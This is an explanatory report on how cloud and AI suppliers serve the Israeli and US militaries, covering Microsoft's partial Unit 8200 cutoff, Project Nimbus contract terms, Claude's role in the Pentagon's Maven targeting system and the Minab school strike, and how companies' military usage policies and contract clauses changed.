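Under the 25 September decision, Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions belonging to a unit of the defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but the Guardian identified it as Unit 8200. He wrote that Microsoft was acting to ensure compliance with its terms, but did not write that Israel had broken its contract. His message addressed only surveillance, not air strikes, on which the company had reported no evidence in May.

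Most of Microsoft's business with Israel continued. The company kept supplying software and cybersecurity, and its account of the relationship in 2026 still lists Azure cloud services and AI translation. The Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* carried an Associated Press report that Microsoft would not say how it would prevent the military from moving the surveillance work to one of these subscriptions.

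An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision had caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. He had an obvious reason to say so, but he may well have been right. *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, published by Ynetnews, cites the Guardian's reporting that the unit had quickly moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre after the August report. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to requests for comment. If the data had already been moved when Microsoft cut off access, the unit still had its archive.

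### How the review ended

Microsoft announced the end of the investigation in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that Covington finished its work after the September announcement without changing its factual findings. Microsoft had given Israeli officials a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with its terms. It did not publish their answer or restore the services.

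Covington also suggested improvements, and Microsoft promised changes in five areas. It will strengthen its human rights checks before signing national security contracts and review its policies when a war or a change in a project alters the risk. Employees will get more guidance on acceptable use and can report concerns anonymously through a new channel.

The fifth change concerns security clearances outside the United States. An employee with a foreign government's security clearance may be unable to share that government's secrets with headquarters. Microsoft does not name Israel, but says it will make changes so that staff understand how to handle such requirements. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in May 2026 that the company had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The Decoder reported that the subsidiary's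 head and several managers responsible for governance left, and that Microsoft France temporarily took charge. The summary does not mention the departures.

Two reviews in just over a year reached opposite conclusions about compliance, although the customer's contract had not changed. The first relied heavily on what employees said, while the second had a specific allegation to check against invoices and emails.

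### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract to provide cloud computing and AI to Israeli government bodies, including the military, from data centres the two companies built in Israel. The first term is seven years. According to an internal Google report, Israel can extend the contract to as many as 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away".

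A public 63-page overview on the Israeli government's procurement website says that Israel has adjusted the suppliers' service agreements and that the adjusted terms "are the only terms that shall apply". Israel's Finance Ministry treats the adjusted terms themselves as confidential, according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). The overview also allows the government to use any service in the supplier's catalogue in any way. A separate document, on third-party software sold through Nimbus, bars all restrictions, including "permitted use" rules.

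The most detailed account appeared in October 2025, when the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. According to +972 Magazine's article, which The Wire republished in full, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if the companies change their policies or Israel breaks their terms of service. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as it likes so long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

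This is in effect an "any lawful use" clause, with Israeli law as the standard. It predates Hegseth's order for similar language at the Pentagon by more than four years. It also goes further, because it reportedly removes the supplier's main remedy as well as its policy. In the documents, Israeli officials explained that they wanted to prevent the companies from deciding "that a certain customer is causing them damage" and ending the service, whether under pressure from employees and shareholders or because a foreign court had ruled against them.

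One earlier report conflicts with this account. The New York Times reviewed Google's internal documents in 2024 for an article that Deccan Herald carried as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. According to those documents, Israel had said that Google could suspend customers who broke its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The leaked contract is probably better evidence, since it is reportedly a final text, while Google's documents describe what the company understood from the negotiations. But neither the contract nor Google's documents are public, and Google might be allowed to suspend individual users but barred from cutting off the government.

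Even if Google has such a right, it may be of little use. After the company won the tender, Google staff wrote in a second internal report that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the way "most advantageous to the customer". When reporters asked in 2021 whether the companies could end the service, a Finance Ministry lawyer said "the answer is no" under the tender requirements.

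### The alleged secret signal

The leaked documents also describe a way for the companies to warn Israel about foreign investigations. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can require an American cloud company to hand over data even if it is stored abroad. A court can also forbid the company to tell the customer, in which case Israel would not know that foreign prosecutors had its files.

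According to the documents, a company that has handed over Israeli data under a gag order must send the Israeli government a payment within 24 hours, which the contract calls "special compensation". The amount in shekels is the foreign country's telephone code, followed by zeros to make four digits. The company pays 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 for Italy, whose code is 39. If the company decides the gag order forbids it even to identify the country, it pays 100,000 shekels, about $30,000.

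Several legal experts, including former American prosecutors, told the Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and that a coded message could break a company's duty to keep an order secret. Other experts thought the arrangement might comply with the letter of the law, though not its spirit. Israeli officials also noted that their demands might conflict with American law, in which case a company would have to break either the contract or the law.

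Amazon said it has no "processes in place to circumvent our confidentiality obligations". Google said it was false to imply that it was involved in illegal activity, and called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law "baseless". Neither company answered when asked whether it had ever used the signal, and the reporting identifies no case in which either did.

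Google's internal papers do not describe the coded payments, but they support another part of the story. According to the papers, Google must tell Israel about foreign legal scrutiny as early as possible and must "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" other governments' requests for access. Google staff warned that this "could cause us to breach international legal orders".

### What Google's advisers warned

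Google knew about most of these problems before it signed. In December 2020 a company lawyer, Edward du Boulay, told executives that if Google won, it would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He wrote that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages over breaches of the permitted uses.

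A confidential report followed in January 2021, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). It warned that Israel could use Google's cloud to facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank. It said Google would have "very limited visibility" into what the customer was doing and could not limit the kinds of information the defence ministry or security service moved to the cloud. The report recommended that Google obtain additional assurances.

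Google had also hired Business for Social Responsibility, a human rights consultancy. The consultancy advised Google to withhold AI and machine learning from the Israeli military, to check that customers were using the services as intended, and to write its AI principles into the contract. Those principles excluded weapons and surveillance at the time, but Google removed that language in February 2025. Google had withheld AI and machine learning tools from sensitive customers in other countries but, according to the New York Times, did not do so in Israel. The Israeli government did not add the principles to the contract.

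Google expected to earn $1.26 billion from the deal over seven years, according to the documents seen by the New York Times, including $525 million from the defence ministry and $208 million from the rest of central government. The Intercept's documents give a figure of $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, which includes sales by the Israeli data centre to banks and other companies. Nimbus also helped Google establish itself with military customers, at a time when its cloud business was smaller than Amazon's or Microsoft's.

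Google defends Nimbus by saying that it serves government ministries that agree to Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the contract is not meant for highly sensitive or classified work, or for military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". The claim about classified work may be accurate, because the internal papers place classified material under a separate contract, code-named Natrolite. Google did not answer questions about its role in that contract. The papers also show that the defence ministry was to be Nimbus's largest single customer and use it for unclassified work. The Washington Post later found that Google Cloud employees had worked directly with the Israeli military to deliver AI tools, as the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre notes.

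### Why the outcomes differed

The contracts explain most of the difference. Microsoft could disable subscriptions under its ordinary terms, without risking the penalties that Google and Amazon would reportedly face. Israel had partly chosen this arrangement. One reason Google and Amazon won Nimbus over Microsoft was reportedly that they were willing to accept Israel's conditions, which meant giving up control. Microsoft was also more exposed to European law, because it held Israeli data in the Netherlands and Ireland, whereas Nimbus provided for data centres inside Israel.

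The companies' visibility into how customers used their services differed less than the outcomes suggest. Microsoft did not read the recordings, and Amazon, when asked about customers, says it does not have "visibility into their workloads." Any cloud company can examine its invoices and emails. Microsoft worried after the fact that staff in Israel had kept things from headquarters. Google, however, accepted such secrecy in advance, which added a barrier to what it could see. It agreed to a team of its own Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the company.

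New reporting casts doubt on the idea that Amazon knew little about how its cloud was used. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud to use its face recognition tool, Rekognition, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Guardian* (2026). Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) adds that the investigation covers the company's role in mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. The army had told Amazon about this use, according to Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026). If so, Amazon could learn what at least one customer was doing without reading any files.

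Outside reporting was necessary in Microsoft's case because the first review had found nothing. The August 2025 report named a unit, a type of data and a country, which gave Covington something to look for, and employee protests added pressure. But press coverage alone was not enough. Reporters had described surveillance data on Amazon's cloud in August 2024, yet the Guardian called Microsoft's September 2025 decision the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military during the war.

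After Ukraine's experience with Starlink, it is easy to see why Israel wanted such a contract. Nimbus protects the government from a similar cut-off, but it is bad for the suppliers, who must keep serving the government whatever they learn about its conduct, and for the people whose calls and photographs the government stores.

The defence ministry appears to have drawn the same conclusion. Globes reported that military computing units had moved large parts of their cloud work to Amazon and Google by May 2026. The ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year on a smaller scale, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software.

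## How are language models used in targeting?

Targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the result afterwards. Language models help with parts of this process, but published accounts disagree about which parts. The US military does much of its targeting work in a single program, the Maven Smart System, which has included a language model since late 2024. Israeli officers searched intercepted calls on rented servers, then checked what they found against the army's own targeting systems.

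### From sensor to strike

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes the current system and draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

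The Pentagon's Maven system can combine drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven, and the number has grown since. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems.

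Image recognition models then search the pictures for objects they have learned to recognise, such as vehicles, and mark each possible target with a yellow box. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* explains how staff get from leads, such as a vehicle in a yellow box, to a list of targets, using a description by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence officers build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with the available weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for individual units. Maven speeds up at least some of these stages, for example by comparing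 classified databases with public material to find more targets.

When an officer selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The officer compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, chooses one and orders the attack. Drones or satellites then show the damage, and staff can add the target to the next list if it is still standing.

CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. That is a large gain in efficiency, but the comparison does not measure how often either cell chose the wrong target.

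### Where Claude fits

Most of these steps are older than language models. Palantir added Claude later, through its AI Platform. A language model works mainly with text and with what other software has already found, such as a truck that image recognition software has detected in a picture.

According to CSIS, Maven's language model tools let officers ask an assistant questions in ordinary English and analyse documents they upload. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, said a language model can also take in thousands of detections from image recognition software and find patterns in them over time. He said it can help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible courses of action. An unnamed official at the same agency estimated that language models make targeting five times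 faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but CSIS gives no data to support the estimate.

Accounts differ on whether Claude recommended targets. Defense One, again following Joshi, reports that Claude did not do so directly and describes it as a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other parts work together. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gives it a larger role. After Claude was added to Maven, Klare writes, commanders could generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The combined system could also read damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

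The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. If an officer asks for every known radar station in order of importance, the assistant could retrieve entries that intelligence staff had already put in the database. One writer might describe this as an interface and another as generating a target list. Even if the model added none of the sites, the ranking affects which ones officers look at first.

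### One target every 86 seconds

The US military used Claude in the attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to two sources in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. President Trump had ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology the day before. The Pentagon did not say exactly what Claude did in the campaign. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the department used it to synthesise documents and make logistics more efficient, among other tasks.

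American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. By 6 April, the 38th day, they had struck more than 13,000, according to White House figures that Klare reports. The White House said all of these were legitimate military targets, but The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

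Striking 1,000 targets in a day means one every 86 seconds. Over the 38 days, the average was about 340 targets a day, or roughly one every four minutes. These figures measure the pace of the strikes, not how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because staff can prepare targets long before a war begins and many people can work on different targets at once. Fifty teams working around the clock would have 72 minutes for each of 1,000 targets if they had one day, and more than eight hours for each if they had a week. The average also doesn't show differences between a fixed base that analysts have studied for years and a missile launcher that a drone has just found. Outsiders can't calculate the review time from the Pentagon's public totals, which don't include how many people checked the targets or when they started.

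Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. That is about 14 seconds per strike. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he was describing planning, so lawyers and intelligence officers may still spend much longer on each target. But one planner with 14 seconds per strike has far fewer chances to notice a target that looks wrong than 50 planners working for two weeks.

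The military regards speed as an advantage in itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". According to Klare, officials also said that rapid strikes stop Iran from rebuilding what it has lost. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, said the opening attack, which killed Iran's supreme leader, would have been almost impossible at that speed and scale without AI. But *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Jones also warned that AI multiplies errors.

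Demand for Maven inside the Pentagon rose with the war. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. The strategic benefit is less clear. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

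### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Published death tolls differ. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. Amnesty International reported more than 150 people killed, including at least 120 children, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Klare gives over 170, most of them students, and Defense One gives 175. The two higher figures were published in the spring, before the lower ones, so they may reflect early counts, but none of these sources explains the difference.

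Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk cruise missile. Defense Secretary Hegseth promised a "thorough probe" in March, but the Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility by June. American officials told The New York Times that the investigation had found the United States responsible.

The preliminary findings, as Defense One summarises them, suggest that the school was targeted because of an outdated record. The building had once belonged to an adjacent Iranian military base and was fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the military with information on foreign forces, apparently missed the change. Central Command apparently failed to check the record against newer data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Defense One concludes that the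 system had produced targets faster than people could verify them. That is plausible, but a badly maintained database can cause the same mistake in a slow campaign.

Early accounts disagree about AI's part in the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and called it "human error in wartime". Klare quotes that judgment and says AI's role is unclear, but he also writes that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. According to O'Connor, by November several news reports citing American officials had blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

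Even the later reports, as O'Connor summarises them, do not establish that Claude contributed to the strike. "AI" in Maven can mean image recognition, the algorithm that matches weapons to targets, or the language model. Claude might have summarised the file on the site or moved the site up a ranked list. It might also have played no part, because a database entry can become a target without a language model processing it. Maven's logs could show whether Claude contributed if they recorded what officers asked it and what it answered. The history of the site's database entry would show when someone last checked it.

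As of 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had released neither these records nor its conclusions. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

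### Did Anthropic know its policy was kept?

In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. (A later section explains why a supplier cannot see this.) He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. He thought the military had followed the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision".

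The Next Web objected that these statements are hard to reconcile, because no one can know whether a user followed the rules without knowing how the user applied the model. The objection is strong if Amodei meant that Anthropic had checked, but he did not claim that, and the company had no way to check.

Amodei may instead have been making an inference. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, and in the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven an officer orders each strike. Someone who knows this, but not what Claude did before the Minab strike, can still reasonably believe that a person approved it. If so, the two statements are consistent, but the second is only an informed guess about the customer's procedures. Amodei could have said that Anthropic had no evidence of a breach and no means of detecting one.

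Amodei's answer also shows how little the policy required. The terms for Pentagon work excluded lethal autonomous warfare but not help with choosing targets. If Claude had moved the school to the top of a list and an officer had approved the strike after a few seconds, the military would still have followed the principle he stated. Anthropic could therefore be right that the military followed its policy even if Claude contributed to the deaths of 120 children.

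### What human approval requires

An officer who clicks to approve a strike formally makes the final decision, but the approval is only a formality unless the officer has time to study the target, evidence from more than one record, and the authority to refuse. The officer who approved the Minab strike may have had plenty of time. If the database listed the school as a military building and nobody checked that entry against recent images, more time would have made little difference.

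Too little time also worsens automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task, in which some participants had a computer aid that was usually right and others had none. Participants with the aid were worse at monitoring the instruments than those without it. They missed events that the computer didn't flag, and sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments showed that it was wrong.

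In a military headquarters, unlike in a flight simulator, a lawyer and several other officers may look at the same target, but extra reviewers help only if they look at different evidence. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan, who created Project Maven, has warned that adding Claude to it could dilute human judgment. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked at a Stanford workshop.

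The military responds that people remain in charge and that Maven gives them better information. Sankar calls targeting a process and says it is wrong to imagine "AI picking the targets". CSIS makes the best case for this view. Maven shows the positions of friendly forces and civilians on the same map as the target, and CSIS argues that it can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. Analysts who once gathered information from several terminals should also have more time to think about it. But they will have that time only if commanders do not use the time saved to strike more targets, and in Iran commanders struck far more.

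Militaries also killed civilians by mistake before AI. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 passengers, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, says such deaths often begin with a false assumption that nobody challenges. He told O'Connor that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies what staff already do, and that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He also said that militaries could ask for tools that help prevent civilian harm but rarely do so.

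In a 2019 American attack in Syria, a person made the final decision after a computer had directed attention to the target. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven, which was still mainly an image recognition system, detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and their friend Barakat, a father of five, lost an arm. He said that the three of them were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

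There was a vehicle, so the detection may have been correct, but the yellow box could not show whether the people inside were fighters. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, examines early use of military AI in Somalia and finds no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced the software, but the timing alone does not prove that the software caused the increase.

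Amir Husain, who has written a book on AI and warfare, told Angelo that the laws of war hold a person accountable "no matter what level of automation is used". That rule does not ensure that the person a court blames for a mistake had a fair chance to notice it.

### The models that replaced Claude

The Pentagon has since moved to other suppliers. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified networks had moved off Anthropic's models and that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In early October, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether, in an article that Prensa Libre republished as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The department had planned to finish by the end of August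 but took longer because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

According to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), the BBC's sources, who included contractors and former military personnel, said that Claude was still analysing data the week before. This contradicts Michael's "months ago" if the work was inside Maven, but not if it was part of the remaining 10% outside it.

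Sankar said in October that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose trained weights anyone can download. He said the change had no operational impact. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Faster answers don't help an officer who lacks time to check them, and neither man published a comparison of how often the models make mistakes in targeting work.

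Michael favors using several models so that the Pentagon never again depends on one supplier. This also makes errors harder to trace, because the people who build AI applications on the system choose which model to use. After another strike like Minab, investigators would first have to find out which company's model the staff had consulted.

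## How have usage policies for military customers changed?

OpenAI and Google, two of the companies whose models replaced Claude in Maven, once published rules that would have barred them from such work. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons. Meta and Anthropic kept their public bans but made exceptions for government customers. By 2026 the Pentagon's usage rights depended mainly on contracts it negotiated privately with each supplier, and the public policies mattered mostly for other users.

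### From bans to exceptions

The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) recorded the text OpenAI removed, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) contains the rules in force since 20 November. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes part of Google's former pledge. The table compares each company's earlier and later rules.

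| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule | US military customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until 10 January 2024: no "weapons development", no "military and warfare" | Version of 20 November 2026: no "weapons development, procurement, or use"; no national security use "without our review and approval" | OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case |
| Anthropic | June 2024: selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence, but bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations remain | February 2026: all lawful national security uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons | The Pentagon rejected the two exceptions and changed suppliers |
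| Meta | Llama licence: no "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The April 2025 licence for Llama 4 repeats the ban | Exempt since November 2024, along with their contractors |
| Google | From 2018: no technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"; no surveillance that violates international norms | Since February 2025: no list of excluded uses, but a promise of "appropriate human oversight" | Since April 2026: "any lawful government purpose" |

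OpenAI did not announce its change in January 2024. It was part of a larger rewrite that the company said made the policy "clearer" and "more readable", and the changelog on its website still lists clarity as the reason. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, then told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted to take on some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The old ban arguably covered even defensive work, so OpenAI had a reason to narrow it, but it could have written an exception for cybersecurity and announced it.

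Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected to the new wording's emphasis on "flexibility and compliance with the law", because much of warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, thought that replacing "warfare" with "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support military operations in other ways. That has since happened. Maven is not itself a weapon, but officers use it to order strikes, and they now do so with OpenAI's models.

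An October 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* already required the company's approval for national security and intelligence work, and the current version adds law enforcement. The weapons ban is now stricter on paper than it was in 2024 because it also covers buying weapons. But OpenAI can exempt a chosen partner, and it gives national security as the example. Exempted customers must still preserve human judgment over the use of force and may not carry out mass domestic surveillance. These conditions come from a separate set of OpenAI principles, which also say that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. A policy that OpenAI published in October 2026 does not by itself change a contract it signed in February, so the conditions bind the Pentagon only if the contract includes them.

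Anthropic also relaxed its rules. Its June 2024 exception covered little more than intelligence analysis, but within two years the company was willing to accept every lawful national security use except fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable for such weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians, and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. Better models could remove the first objection but not the second. Anthropic added that, to its knowledge, neither restriction had affected a single government mission.

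Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, under a licence that bans military use. In November 2024 it exempted American defence and national security agencies and the companies that work for them, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an older Llama model. The ban had not stopped them, because Meta cannot see who runs a downloaded model or switch it off. The exemption therefore mattered in practice mainly to American contractors, who had reason to worry about breaking the licence.

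Unlike a usage policy, the pledge Google wrote after its employees protested against Project Maven in 2018 limited the projects Google itself would pursue and set no rules for customers. Google later dropped it, which required no one else's consent. Its executives argued at the time that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to protect people and support national security. That is a serious reason to work with the Pentagon, but it does not explain why Google gave up the whole pledge instead of narrowing it.

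### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy that aimed to remove all suppliers' limits. In the Department of War (2026) memorandum he gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to all the department's contracts for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman notes that these words can also cover technical limits. If a supplier removes a ban from its contract but the model is still trained to refuse the same requests, the military cannot use it for everything the law allows.

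Hegseth gave little separate justification for the clause. It appears in a paragraph headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", which mostly attacks diversity programmes and ideological "tuning" of models. His reasons have to be inferred from the rest of the memorandum, which describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He wants soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not found in a statute.

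Under such a schedule, a standard clause would save the Pentagon from renegotiating restrictions for every new model, and a commander using several companies' models would not have to remember whose rules applied to which. The clause removes only the supplier's additional rules. The Constitution, surveillance statutes and the law of armed conflict still apply. But according to Tillipman, a supplier that disagrees with the government's reading of the law has no real-time check on that reading.

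The Pentagon has since written contract language for the memorandum's other demand, ideological neutrality. On 20 October it sent its buyers templates that they can adapt to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The templates require contractors to provide enough information to judge whether a language model is truthful and neutral. According to the templates, contractors further from the original developer will usually have less of this information, which is a problem for any rule that has to pass through a prime contractor.

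The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a similar clause. An early draft would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and forbidden models to refuse requests because of the supplier's own policies. GSA pulled back from that licence in its June draft, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It issued the clause in the autumn, after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. Suppliers must now tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's guardrails, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA published its drafts for industry to criticise, whereas the Pentagon negotiated its terms with one company at a time.

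### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI published some of the terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

The opening sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It then adds "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". The reference to applicable law adds no further limit, because the first phrase already restricts use to lawful purposes. The military sets its own operational requirements. The protocols could be a real limit, but the published terms do not list them or state who decides whether one is well established.

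Under the next sentence, the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The word "independently" may exempt a system from the ban if a person supervises it, however loosely. The condition matters more, because it makes the ban depend on another rule. The same sentence also bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions, but only where law, regulation or Department policy requires a person's approval.

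If the Pentagon wanted a model to choose targets for a drone that attacks without further approval, Anthropic's exception would have forbidden it. OpenAI's wording would forbid it only if another rule required human control of the drone. The obvious candidate is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Because "judgment" is a looser word than "control", a government lawyer could argue that the commander who launched the drone exercised enough judgment, and that no policy requires a person to control each attack. If that argument succeeded, OpenAI's ban would not apply.

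The next sentence requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. This requirement is useful, and it also suggests that the parties expected AI to be used in such systems.

### If the Pentagon changes its policy

The Pentagon can revise the current directive on its own. Suppose the directive did require human control of the drone, and a defense secretary removed that requirement in 2027. If "Department policy" means the policy in force when the military uses the model, OpenAI's ban would cover less from that day, without any change to the contract.

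OpenAI rejects this reading. It says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must meet the current standards even if it later lowers them. The published text supports this only in part. The sentence about testing cites the directive with its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The surveillance terms name the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, but those years are part of the laws' usual names, and Congress has amended both laws many times.

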